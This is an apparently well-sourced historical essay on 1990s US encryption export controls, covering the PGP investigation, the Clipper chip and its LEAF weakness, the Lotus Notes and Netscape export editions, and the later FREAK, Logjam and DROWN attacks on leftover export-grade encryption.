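Zimmermann wrote in his 1994 preface that PGP's "forbidden" flavor gave it "an extra popularity kick" and that press coverage of his case had made it better known. The *Phil Zimmermann Legal Defense Fund Appeal* argued that PGP must work because no other encryption package had drawn so much government attention, and claimed that PGP had hundreds of thousands of users. *Zimmermann's PGP*, a press profile from October 1993, called him "something of a folk hero among hackers".

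The investigation also gave opponents of the controls a spokesman and a cause. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, provided money and legal help. Zimmermann testified before Congress while he was a target and again a few months after the case closed, when he supported a Senate bill to relax the export rules. He also gave evidence in Bernstein's lawsuit.

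The case's contribution to PGP's popularity is much less certain. The translations and the volunteer developers came before the Customs investigation, and Zimmermann attributed the "feeding frenzy" after the first release to pent-up demand. The estimate of users came from people raising money for him, and nobody can say how many would have adopted PGP if Customs had ignored it. His later claim that the controversy brought down the export restrictions is even harder to test, because software companies were pressing for the same change for commercial reasons.

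Zimmermann was also an unusual target. He gave his software away for political reasons, had no export sales to protect, and was famous enough to attract lawyers who worked for free. A small firm that received the same subpoena might have dropped encryption from its products, and a graduate student might never have posted a program. Neither would have had much reason to announce it, while people who defied the controls had good reason to publicize it. The surviving documents therefore probably understate deterrence, though it is impossible to tell from one case by how much.

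## The Clipper chip and key escrow, 1993 to 1998

In April 1993, while Customs agents were investigating PGP, the Clinton administration announced a plan to put strong encryption that police could still decrypt into American telephones. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a longer key than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and two government agencies would keep the keys to every chip. Use would be voluntary, but the government hoped to make the chip common by declaring it a federal standard, buying equipment that contained it and, in time, easing its export. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) quotes Vice President Al Gore promising "better encryption to individuals and businesses" while still meeting the needs of law enforcement and national security.

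### AT&T's telephone device

The Clipper plan began with the TSD-3600, a device AT&T announced in 1992 that fitted between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Wiretappers could then do little against it. That November, Attorney General William Barr recused himself from the matter and left the FBI's director, William Sessions, to deal with AT&T.

*Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a secret briefing for the National Security Council, described the arrangement. AT&T would make 10,000 devices by 1 April 1993, and the government would buy 9,000 with Clipper inside. Each would cost about $1,000, half the price of the secure telephones the FBI was then buying. The $9 million would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

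AT&T recalled the DES models, which quickly disappeared from the market. Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in those years, recalled in his memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government offered its purchase as an incentive for the company to cooperate. He also recalled that the NSA designed the system hurriedly after learning of AT&T's plans. The cipher itself was older (the NSA's technical report on it dates from May 1991), so the hurry was probably in fitting it into a telephone.

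AT&T had withdrawn a lawful product from the US market although no rule required it to. But few other firms would have been as easy to persuade, because the government had ordered nine-tenths of the planned production and the same AT&T unit built secure telephones for federal agencies.

### How the police could decrypt a call

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was a secret NSA design with an 80-bit key, which has nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as many possible values as a 56-bit DES key. Each chip also held a 32-bit serial number and two permanent 80-bit keys that its owner could not read. The unit key was unique to the chip, and the family key was shared by all chips that could communicate with it.

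When one AT&T device called another, the two agreed on a new session key for that call and loaded it into their chips. The sending chip then produced a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which traveled with the call. To make it, the chip encrypted the session key with its unit key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a number used to detect changes in data, to the 80-bit result. Finally, it encrypted the whole package with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a LEAF with a correct checksum.

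A police wiretapper would record the LEAF along with the scrambled call and decrypt it with the family key to get the serial number. With a court order or other legal authority, the police would take that number to two escrow agents, each of which held an 80-bit component of the unit key. One component alone revealed nothing about the unit key. To reconstruct it, the police would compare the two components bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. They could then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

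The unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt every call the device had made or would make. An industry organization raised this point when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, proposed the system as a federal standard. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that procedures for handling the key were outside the standard, and that designers could add technical limits to later chips.

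The two components also had to come together when the chips were programmed. In the procedure Sessions described, two organizations would each create a random number on a laptop and bring it on a floppy disk to a secure room at Mykotronx, the chip's manufacturer. A single workstation there would combine the numbers and generate the chips' keys from the result. NIST acknowledged that the chip had no built-in control requiring two parties, and it relied on administrative safeguards instead. Sessions warned that anyone who stole the list of chip keys might be able to listen to calls without authorization.

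NIST would not publish Skipjack because anyone who knew the cipher could build a device without escrow. It also confined the system to hardware, since users could easily alter software. The chips therefore had to resist reverse engineering. An early estimate was that they would withstand specialized laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years.

### The case for access and the public's answer

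Police had rarely encountered encryption on wiretaps because it was expensive and hard to use, but officials expected cheap products to change that. The FBI credited electronic surveillance with helping to imprison tens of thousands of criminals over 25 years. Officials argued that escrow would preserve the access courts could already authorize and give ordinary callers, who had almost no protection, a cipher stronger than DES.

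Later figures suggest that the police lost less to encryption than they had feared. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which lists 3,194 wiretaps. Police met encryption in six of them and recovered the evidence in all six. He explains that investigators could usually get the readable text, or the keys, from a computer that handled the communication. The figures leave out cases where police expected encryption and so did not request a wiretap, and they predate the spread of encrypted phone messaging.

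NIST invited comments on the standard in July 1993 and heard from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. Nearly all of the industry organizations and individuals opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from outside government, and more than 80 percent of the 298 repeated the foundation's points. But the opponents also included trade associations and large computer industry organizations. A member of NIST's advisory board called the notice "content-free", and seven federal organizations complained that the government had not released the details of the system.

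| Objection | Industry organizations | Individuals | NIST's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard may be a first step toward banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | Use is voluntary, and the administration will not propose laws limiting encryption |
| It may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | Police need legal authority to get the keys |
| The algorithm is secret | 15 | 193 | Secrecy prevents use of the cipher without escrow, and independent experts have examined it |
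| It will make US firms less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 | Firms remain free to make other products |
| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 | The administration wants to make strong encryption widely available and affordable |

The last reply did not answer the objection, because criminals could buy something else as long as other encryption stayed legal. Supporters of the chip had a better argument, which was that criminals also telephone banks and suppliers, and would have to use Clipper if all those businesses did. This argument held only if the chip dominated the market, which a voluntary standard could not guarantee.

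Officials had recognized this problem before the announcement. The FBI's *Encryption* (1993), a briefing document sent to the National Security Council on 19 February 1993, concluded that technical solutions would "only work if they are incorporated into *all* encryption products", and that this required legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained the document under the Freedom of Information Act and made it public in August 1995. According to EPIC, the NSA and the Justice Department shared the FBI's conclusion. A member of the Cypherpunks mailing list compared the FBI's words with the May 1994 Senate testimony of Assistant Attorney General Jo Ann Harris, who had said that escrow was voluntary.

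Both statements could be true, since the FBI can want a law that the President declines to request. But the 200 individuals who feared a later prohibition were right about what the FBI wanted, and the House Intelligence Committee's failed substitute for the SAFE Act would have given the FBI most of it.

### Blaze's attack on the LEAF

Escrow could work only if nobody could use Skipjack without sending a valid LEAF. Blaze could test this because the NSA gave him prototype cards for encrypting email and files on personal computers. The cards contained a chip closely related to Clipper, with the same escrow system, and his software could send commands to them directly.

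In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) explained that a receiving chip could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside a LEAF was genuine, because it had the family key and the session key but not the sender's unit key. It could only verify the checksum. The cards rejected an old LEAF and any LEAF with a single altered bit, but a sender could generate 128 random bits, test them on his own card and try again until one string passed.

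A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. When a chip decrypts a random string with the family key, the checksum part also comes out random, so each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender therefore needs 65,536 guesses on average. Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds to test each one:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

That is an average. Half of all searches would finish within about 29 minutes, and roughly one in twenty would take more than two hours. The search is easy to split among several cards, and Blaze calculated that 60 of them would find a passing string in under 45 seconds.

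Any unmodified device would accept the forged LEAF and decrypt the message. Police who decrypted the LEAF would find a correct checksum, but only random bits in place of the serial number and session key. Blaze tried the method in a file encryption program, which worked exactly like the approved version except for a background delay of 30 to 50 minutes.

The delay made the attack impractical for telephone calls, because the devices chose the session key only when a call began. Blaze thought that calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. In 1995, however, Yair Frankel and Moti Yung published a second attack that worked in real time, by attaching one device's LEAF to another device's messages. Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow could do so even more simply, by having the receiver's card generate a LEAF and load it back into itself. The sender then did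 not need to transmit one.

A draft of Blaze's paper reached the front page of the *New York Times* in mid-1994. In a fact sheet that circulated as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), NIST said that the system still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications that police could lawfully tap, and that the attack did not undermine users' security. Blaze agreed that his methods did not help eavesdroppers. But he had shown that users with modified software could communicate securely without giving police access, and he expected such software to spread over the internet as other programs did.

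Designers could have repaired the checksum by lengthening it from 16 bits to 32, which would have raised the average search time on one card to more than five years. To make room in the 128-bit LEAF, Blaze suggested including only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and letting the police find the other 16 by trial, which he thought would take a few seconds at most. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that this design, made in secret and in some haste, was poor than that every escrow system is flawed. It was much harder to prevent two users from cooperating to evade escrow.

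Nobody tried to stop the research. NSA staff agreed in advance that Blaze could publish, and he found them "extremely good natured" about the result. Some AT&T executives could not understand why their own laboratory would publicize faults in a system the company was selling, but the laboratory's managers defended him. Zimmermann was still under investigation for a program that had gone abroad. Blaze was analyzing a government design in the United States with the NSA's permission, so his experience is weak evidence of how officials would have treated an unwelcome new cipher.

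### Why few people bought it

Other firms showed little interest, and Blaze says AT&T was the only company to produce a full Clipper product. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, his notes on photographs of the device, attributes its poor sales to the escrow feature and the high price. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them. Clipper was defunct by 1996, and the NSA published Skipjack in June 1998.

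Sales are an imperfect measure of what the public thought of escrow. The device cost over $1,000, few Americans bought telephone encryption of any kind, and AT&T had withdrawn the DES version, so no one can compare sales of the two versions. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For the 9,000 devices in the FBI's plan, the running cost alone comes to nearly $1,800 per device per year, so the system made financial sense only if far more people used it.

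Blaze doubts that a sounder chip would have succeeded. By the 1990s programmers could add encryption to a product in software at almost no cost per copy, while Clipper required a special chip. That added cost mattered most for the cheap, mass-market products that the policy most needed to reach. The growing database of keys would also have attracted thieves and spies.

### Export permission in exchange for key recovery

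The government had more leverage over exporters. In 1994, the State Department's arms rules covered the Clipper standard, and NIST said that exporters could get licenses to supply escrow products to US companies and individuals abroad. Broader export was still under review. These terms were narrower than Blaze remembers, as he recalls Clipper as an offer of strong encryption that firms could freely export.

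Officials next turned to software, which NIST had called too easy to alter. In August 1995 they announced a workshop where companies could help draft standards for software key escrow (EPIC, 1995). Edwards (1995), in notes from the September meeting, described a standard that only federal agencies would have to follow, so it would have affected only companies that sold to the government. The Secretary of Commerce would sign it after a 90-day public comment period. The administration had also proposed letting firms export software with keys longer than 40 bits if an approved third party held copies of the keys. This proposal mattered to any software firm with foreign customers.

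The November 1996 offer went further. For two years, firms could export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to building key recovery, as officials now called escrow. EFF nicknamed the policy "Clipper 3.11", apparently after a version of Microsoft Windows. Clipper had been a finished design that companies could adopt or ignore, whereas the new policy let them export products with stronger encryption immediately in return for a promise of future engineering work.

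This offer was the most direct use of export law to influence what American firms developed. A company that accepted it had to build a feature the government wanted, and if the company sold one version everywhere, as many did, its American customers would get that feature too. Firms that sold only in the United States had no reason to accept.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (1998), many businesses and consumer groups thought key recovery was desirable for keys that were lost, stolen or corrupted, but they wanted the market to drive its development. They also objected to the government having any say over who could hold the keys, according to a later Congressional Research Service report. A business that loses the key to its archive needs a spare, but if it loses the key to a telephone call, it can call again. Police, however, wanted to get the keys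 to calls and messages in transit without the user's knowledge.

In 1997 Harold Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ten other specialists, including Blaze and Ronald Rivest, examined the government's requirements. They concluded that any system with key recovery would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without it. This would be true even without a mistake like Clipper's short checksum, because a second route to the keys gives attackers another target, and someone has to staff and guard it for as long as the keys matter. Supporters of lawful access could reply that a society may reasonably accept some extra risk in return for solving crimes. The specialists' report assessed the risk and expense of that access but could not settle how much the access was worth.

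The Justice Department also wanted powers it could not get through an agreement with exporters. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* lists a draft bill the department prepared in 1996 to create a national key recovery infrastructure. By EPIC's account, the bill would have allowed access to keys without a warrant in many circumstances and made it a crime to use encryption in committing another crime.

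The Bureau of Export Administration dropped the key recovery condition at the end of 1998. By then, Deep Crack had made permission to export 56-bit products less valuable to firms than it had been in 1996, and the government had less to lose by granting it. Key recovery had not become a normal feature of American software, and the government abandoned the effort when it later relaxed the controls.

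## The products: what US firms shipped, withheld and moved abroad

While the government pressed for key recovery, American software firms kept selling abroad under the 40-bit limit. Some sold a version with weaker encryption, some left encryption out, and some relied on programmers in other countries to write it. Several of their engineers explained these choices on public mailing lists.

### Two editions of one browser

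Netscape invented the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website. The browser opens a connection by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the site chooses one. The site also supplies a public key, which the browser uses to encrypt a secret. Both sides then compute the session's shared key from that secret. The US edition of Netscape's Navigator browser used 128-bit shared keys, usually with public keys of 1,024 bits or more. The international edition was limited to 40-bit shared keys and 512-bit public keys.

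This design let export limits weaken American websites. A site could use only the encryption methods that a visitor's browser offered, so a Chicago bank with the strongest server software still got a 40-bit connection from a customer using the international edition of the browser. If the bank switched off the weak methods, that customer could not connect, so American sites that wanted foreign visitors left those methods on.

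Many Americans had the export version too. In *Re: Netscape does the right thing* (1996), a message to the Cypherpunks list, the Netscape engineer Jeff Weinstein wrote that the company's first production run for US shops had contained the export version, although the boxes were labelled "not for export". He said the marketing staff had not thought the difference mattered. After he explained it, Netscape switched to the 128-bit version, which by October 1996 had been in the shops for a year. The export rules had given Netscape a reason to make the weaker version, but it was sold in US shops through carelessness, not because any rule required it.

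A domestic edition could also leak abroad. Shops didn't worry much about this, and another subscriber to the list reported a store that sold the 128-bit browser for $29 without asking for a passport. Downloads were riskier for Netscape, because the company itself would be making the file available to foreigners. Weinstein (1995), in *Re: Spam the Sign!*, wrote that company lawyers had warned that executives could go to jail if Netscape offered the strong version for download, even from a site that tried to screen out foreign visitors. He apologized to Linux users, who could not even buy that version. Although the rule was unclear, a small internet provider called c2.org was already running a screened site. Its operator had copied the checks used by RSA Data Security, the company that licensed the RSA algorithm, and had not asked the NSA.

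Firms grew bolder in the summer of 1996. That July a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that the "US-Only" test version of Navigator was available on campus, and Floyd (1996), in *Netscape 3.0b5a US-ONLY & Netscape Gold 3.0b5a available in outland*, warned users about the ITAR. In August, Microsoft (1996) offered a free download of a 128-bit version of Internet Explorer to people who wanted "the highest level of security on the Internet". Americans could now get strong encryption free, but only if they knew to look for it. As late as 1999, Netscape's download page had a longer route to the 128-bit edition than to the weak one. Many people claim that most Americans ended up with the international browser for this reason. The download page makes that plausible, but it doesn't show how many people gave up on getting the 128-bit edition.

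The two editions also differed less than their names suggest. In June 1997 the government let Netscape export 128-bit server software to certified banks. Customers abroad did not need a new browser, according to the company's announcement, which a subscriber posted to the Cypherpunks list as *Netscape, 128-bit export* (1997). A special certificate from VeriSign, a firm that vouches for the identity of websites, switched the international browser to strong encryption, so that browser must already have contained the 128-bit code. In the same year an Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, wrote Fortify, a free patch that turned on strong encryption for every site. This fits the National Research Council committee's view that a second version cost little to program. Separate distribution and legal risk probably burdened Netscape more.

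Netscape's public complaints need more careful reading than its engineers' messages. In December 1995 the company published a statement against the administration's plan to allow exports of 64-bit products with key escrow. Weinstein (1995) forwarded it to the list as *Netscape announces position against GAK* ("government access to keys"). Netscape said the plan was compelling firms to make two versions of their products, which it called inefficient. But it already made two versions under the existing rules, and it gave no figure for the cost. It was more specific about the plan's domestic effect, saying that products with escrow would not work with products without it, so Americans who wanted to communicate with people abroad would need the escrowed kind, although no law required it.

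### How long a weak key held out

The first public attacks on Netscape's 40-bit keys took eight days each. In August 1995 a group of volunteers on the internet, with their computers sharing the work, found another in less than 32 hours. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, needed three and a half hours to win a 40-bit contest that RSA Data Security had set. He used about 250 idle workstations, which together tested some 100 billion keys an hour. He was somewhat lucky, because the full search would have taken 11 hours:

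2⁴⁰ ÷ 10¹¹ keys per hour ≈ 11 hours

Goldberg spent nothing on equipment, since the university already owned the machines. Any large office had as many.

DES's 56-bit keys took longer to break. Volunteers solved RSA's first DES contest in June 1997, after searching for about four months on computers across the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation built its Deep Crack machine for less than $250,000, with more than 1,800 custom chips that together tested about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers together solved another DES contest in a little over 22 hours.

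The table gives the time each system would have needed to try every key. An average search takes half as long.

| Key length | Possible keys | Goldberg's 250 workstations (1997) | Deep Crack (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 82 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 21,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10²³ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

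If Deep Crack ran for three years and found a DES key every 4.6 days on average, it would find about 240 keys, and its price would work out to roughly $1,000 per key before electricity and staff. A 40-bit key would have taken it about six seconds and cost one or two cents. By 1998 a modest company could therefore afford to read 40-bit traffic in bulk, but anyone reading 56-bit traffic still had to choose targets.

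The international edition of Netscape's browser used 40-bit keys through version 4.51 and 56-bit keys from version 4.6, according to SillyDog701's *Which encryption level of Netscape browser do I have?*, a guide on an enthusiast's website. Foreign customers got the longer keys only after the rule change at the end of 1998, by which time Deep Crack had already broken a 56-bit key.

Netscape overstated the danger to 64-bit keys. It claimed in a 1995 statement that "recent experience" had shown that attackers could break one, but the attacks that year were on 40-bit keys. A 64-bit key takes 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times as much work. At the rate of the volunteers who broke a 40-bit key in 32 hours, that would take more than 60,000 years. The first public success against a 64-bit key came in 2002, after volunteers had worked on it for almost five years. Netscape did have a fair point that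 64 bits would not be enough for long, since ten machines like Deep Crack could have searched all 64-bit keys in eight months.

Some weaknesses had nothing to do with the law. In September 1995 Goldberg and David Wagner, another Berkeley student, found that an ordinary programming mistake made Netscape's browser choose its keys predictably. They could work out a key in a few hours at most on a single workstation, and a longer key would not have helped.

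### Lotus Notes and the government's 24 bits

The 1995 attacks embarrassed firms whose foreign customers were paying for security. Lotus, whose Notes program handled email and shared documents for large companies, responded with a compromise. Ray Ozzie, president of Iris Associates, the developer of Notes for Lotus, announced it at a San Francisco conference on 17 January 1996. The press release, circulated as *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), promised foreign customers keys as strong as the 64-bit keys in the North American edition, without key escrow.

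Charlie Kaufman, who worked at Iris, posted Lotus's technical explanation to the Cypherpunks list in *Re: Lotus Notes* (Kaufman 1996). According to the paper, Lotus Notes chose a random 64-bit key for each piece of confidential data. The International Edition then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the data in what Lotus called a "workfactor reduction field". The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and search for the other 40, while everyone else had to search all 64.

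A machine as fast as Deep Crack would have needed 12 seconds to find a message's key with the help of the private key, and six and a half years without it. Lotus named only "the U.S. government" as the private key's holder. The holder was presumably the NSA, which advised on encryption licenses and would have had to do the searching.

Lotus had to stop users from stripping out the field that gave the government 24 bits of the key, the same problem that had defeated Clipper. It had the receiving program rebuild the field from the session key and the government's public key, compare it with the one that had arrived, and refuse to decrypt if they differed. Users would have to modify the software at both ends to get around this check. Lotus also had to mix random padding into the field and send that padding to the recipient in encrypted form. Otherwise an eavesdropper could have tried all 2²⁴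 values for the 24 bits until one produced the same field, and then searched the other 40 bits just as the government would.

The scheme gave the government easier access than Clipper had, because it involved no escrow agents. Nobody outside the government held any part of the Notes private key, so outsiders could not check how often officials used it. Anyone who stole the key would also have had to break only 40 bits to read any International Edition document.

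American customers were also partly exposed. Lotus left the field out of data that only the North American edition used, so a US company had full 64-bit protection until it shared documents with a foreign office that ran the International Edition. For other functions, the two editions used the largest key size that both supported. Lotus wrote that this arrangement "came at no small cost" and that the company still opposed the regulations behind it.

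The North American edition was not especially strong either, but the immediate reason was licensed code rather than the export rules. Kaufman explained that Lotus had licensed its encryption code from another company, and the code allowed at most 64-bit shared keys and 760-bit public keys. Iris planned to raise the limits for domestic customers but had to keep new versions compatible with copies already in use. Kaufman did not know whether the government would have allowed more than 64 bits abroad, because Iris had not been able to offer more.

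Unlike most critics of the controls, Lotus conceded in its paper that they had succeeded by one important measure, because "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged". Lotus wanted the rules gone, so it had no motive to exaggerate their success. It had less reason to consider whether low demand was partly responsible, as the National Research Council committee thought.

### Code that programmers took out

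Commercial firms could sell one edition at home and another abroad, but programmers who published source code on the internet released a single edition to the whole world. When they removed a feature to comply with export controls, Americans lost it too.

Apache, a free program for running websites, lost a feature to the export controls in 1995. It descended from a web server written at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. That server did no encryption itself, but it contained hooks, places in the code from which it could call a separate encryption program for Privacy Enhanced Mail, an email encryption standard. According to a note in Apache's documentation, NCSA told the project on 17 May 1995 that the NSA considered even these hooks illegal to distribute abroad.

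NCSA advised the Apache volunteers to remove the code but did not order them to. They removed it, along with every earlier version of Apache on their site. They explained that few sites used the feature and that they did not want to become "martyrs" or have the project's computer confiscated. They planned to link to any foreign site that offered patches to restore the feature.

The extent of the government's blame is uncertain. Officials reportedly denied later that they had ever called hooks illegal, and a developer who looked into the matter could not settle it. The Apache volunteers still removed code because of a secondhand warning rather than take the risk, which is good evidence that vague rules deterred people beyond the effect of any formal decision.

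Other programmers read the rules the same way. Weinstein wrote in January 1996 that a program designed to accept plug-in encryption was "generally agreed" to need a license, as encryption itself did. MIT had removed both the encryption code and the calls to it from "bones", the version of its login system Kerberos that it released for people outside the country. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker 2000), by Frank Hecker of the Mozilla browser project, traces this reading to the wording of the Commerce Department's list, which covered software "specially designed or modified" to use encryption software. A general-purpose connection that happened to work with an encryption program was presumably exempt. The rules thus gave programmers a reason to leave out the feature that would have let users easily add strong encryption.

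The best-known case is Mozilla, the source code of Netscape's next browser, which the company published on 31 March 1998 without the encryption. Glave (1998), in *Aussies Out to Give Mozilla Crypto Punch*, attributed the removal to Netscape's license for RSA's algorithms, which the company could not pass on to the public. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that Netscape had been "forced to strip" the code and presented the removal as a matter of export law.

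Posting the code would have required an export license, and Hecker judged that the government would almost never grant one. The exceptions for products with weak encryption did not help, because they covered only finished programs. Anyone with the source code of a 56-bit program could have lengthened the key.

Export law held back most of the Mozilla browser's SSL code, and RSA's patent held back an essential piece of it for another seven months. The Bureau of Export Administration allowed the export of published encryption source code on 14 January 2000. Four weeks later, an alliance between Netscape and Sun Microsystems released the code without the RSA algorithm (Hecker, 2000, *Mozilla Crypto FAQ*). RSA put its patent into the public domain on 6 September 2000, two weeks before it expired, and the programmers then began to write the missing part.

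On 2 April 1998, two days after Netscape released its browser code, Metzger (1998), in *mozilla w/ssl... already!*, reported that a group in Australia had added SSL to it. The group's ten members included the developers of a free SSL library that they could connect to the browser. They had produced a first working version, not a finished product, and their speed depended on years of earlier work by people whom the US rules did not cover.

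### Encryption written abroad

The most important of those people was Eric Young, an Australian who in 1995 published SSLeay, a free library with the full-strength encryption that American firms could not export. His colleague Tim Hudson built it into other programs. RSA's public-key method was patented only in the United States, so they needed no license to use it in Australia. By the end of the decade, C2Net, the California company that had grown out of c2.org, was using SSLeay in its web server. The export rules let Americans freely import and run foreign encryption but barred American programmers from helping to write it.

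After Young released SSLeay, someone from the State Department telephoned Netscape to ask whether it had given him any help, according to Weinstein (1996) in *Re: Crippled Notes export encryption*. Young had worked alone from Netscape's published specification and tested his program over the internet, so the company was not at fault. Weinstein thought officials would have treated any assistance as a conspiracy. He also thought Netscape could avoid the rules only by developing its entire browser outside the United States, which he called "a very drastic move", and the company chose to lobby instead.

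The Commerce Department's rules made it difficult to move only part of a product's development abroad. A foreign product that contained a controlled American component could still need a US license, and so could an American's technical help to a foreign developer. OpenBSD, a free operating system that Theo de Raadt ran from Calgary starting in 1995, therefore kept its encryption work outside the United States. Canada did not restrict exports of free, publicly available encryption software, so the project could include strong encryption in a single version for everyone, including Americans, provided that no programmer in the United States wrote that part. The volunteers who took over the SSLeay encryption library in late 1998 and renamed it OpenSSL also worked without American contributors.

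RSA Data Security found a way to profit from foreign work when it opened a laboratory in Brisbane in January 1999, with Young and Hudson in charge. According to a *Wired* report excerpted in Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach*, the aims were to bypass the export rules and hire two renowned engineers. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan 1999) gives a much fuller account. McLellan was a consultant to RSA's parent company and admired the venture, though he said he did not know its inner details.

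According to McLellan, the company had to prove to American and Australian officials that no US technology or staff had gone into the new product. Young discarded every part of SSLeay whose foreign origin he could not document. He rewrote the ciphers RC2 and RC4 from publicly available papers, and RSA's engineers produced the original RC4 code to show that his was different. Officials eventually certified the software library as entirely Australian, and Australia licensed its sale to all but a few countries.

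Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told readers to take the announcement "with a grain of salt". Australia cooperated closely with the United States on such matters, and he suspected that the export rules were a convenient way to publicize a move made for business reasons. Some evidence supports both men's views. In June 1998 an Australian defense official had suggested that Young and Hudson belonged in jail for distributing SSLeay, although a minister quickly praised Australia's generous rules. RSA also had a commercial reason to hire Young, since it already used his DES code in its American products. But RSA owned the original RC4 code, and would hardly have paid him to write a new version unless export law had made the original unusable.

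Sun Microsystems had tried something similar with a Russian company, which McLellan called a "frontal attack" on the controls. An Irish official claimed that his country's relaxed policy on encryption exports had attracted more than 400 foreign companies, but he was promoting Ireland, which also offered low taxes, so the figure is weak evidence that encryption policy drew them. The documented cases involve particular products and small teams rather than an exodus of the American software industry, and Netscape's decision to stay is probably more typical.

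### Weak keys still in service in 2015

The government removed the key length limits in January 2000, but the weak encryption methods stayed in the software. Website operators had kept them for customers with old browsers, and libraries such as OpenSSL included them to work with American products. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to use these methods to attack people with modern browsers.

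| Attack | Announced | Share of servers affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web pages (HTTPS); 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust | 7 to 11 hours and about $70 to $100 for each 512-bit key |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular | About a week of computing in advance, then about a minute for each connection |
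| DROWN | March 2016 | 33% of HTTPS servers | Under 8 hours and about $440 for each decrypted session |

FREAK exploited the 512-bit public keys of the international browsers. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, intercepted the browser's opening message and changed its request from strong to export-grade encryption. A server that still supported export-grade encryption replied with a temporary 512-bit key. The browser had not asked for one, but a bug in OpenSSL and several other libraries made it accept the key and use it to encrypt the session's secret. If the attacker had already factored the key, which means finding the two prime numbers whose product it contains, he could then read and alter the traffic.

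An attacker usually had plenty of time to factor an export-grade key. Green (2015) explained in *Attack of the week* that servers running Apache's standard encryption module created one such key when they started and reused it for as long as they ran, so an attacker could factor it once and then attack every vulnerable visitor. The researchers reported, in an announcement reproduced by the security database Vulners, that they had rented computers from Amazon and factored the keys of several servers behind www.nsa.gov. The sites of the White House, the Internal Revenue Service and the FBI's tip line were also vulnerable. Export policy had created the weakness that put visitors to these government sites at risk, although the agencies could have switched off the old methods at any time after the rules changed.

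The Logjam attack targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way for a browser and a server to agree on a shared key. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that both sides know. Most of an attacker's work depends only on that prime, so one long computation can be reused against every connection that uses it. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues found that 82 percent of vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime. According to their slides, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the initial computation took 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores and another 120 hours on 288 cores. After that, breaking each connection took about 70 seconds on 36 cores. The slides trace the most common prime to a 2005 version of Apache. By then, American companies had not needed to weaken products for export for five years, and the weak setting survived through habit.

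DROWN used a still older system, the second version of SSL, which Netscape released in 1995. Some servers still accepted it with 40-bit export keys, often for email, while using the same long-term public key for their modern web traffic. An attacker who had recorded about a thousand modern connections could send the old system tens of thousands of specially constructed messages, break the 40-bit keys in its replies, and use the results to decrypt one of the recorded connections. An up-to-date browser didn't protect its user, because the weakness was in the server.

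These shares measure how many servers were open to attack, not how many were attacked, and FREAK and Logjam also required the attacker to control the victim's connection. Operators of the vulnerable servers responded unevenly. *The FREAK Attack*, a page by the internet scanning project Censys, reported that the vulnerable share fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent among servers with trusted certificates, but only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent among the million most popular domains. Later in March 2015, researchers at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, scanned 22.7 million servers and found that 9.7 percent still offered 512-bit keys, according to SecurityWeek.

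Software makers have since removed most of the remaining export-grade encryption. The major browsers began to reject short Diffie-Hellman primes after Logjam. OpenSSL deleted its 40-bit and 56-bit methods in 2016, and TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption standard completed in 2018, has no export-grade methods. Current browsers will not accept such methods even if a neglected server still offers them.

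## Surveys and cost estimates of the 1990s

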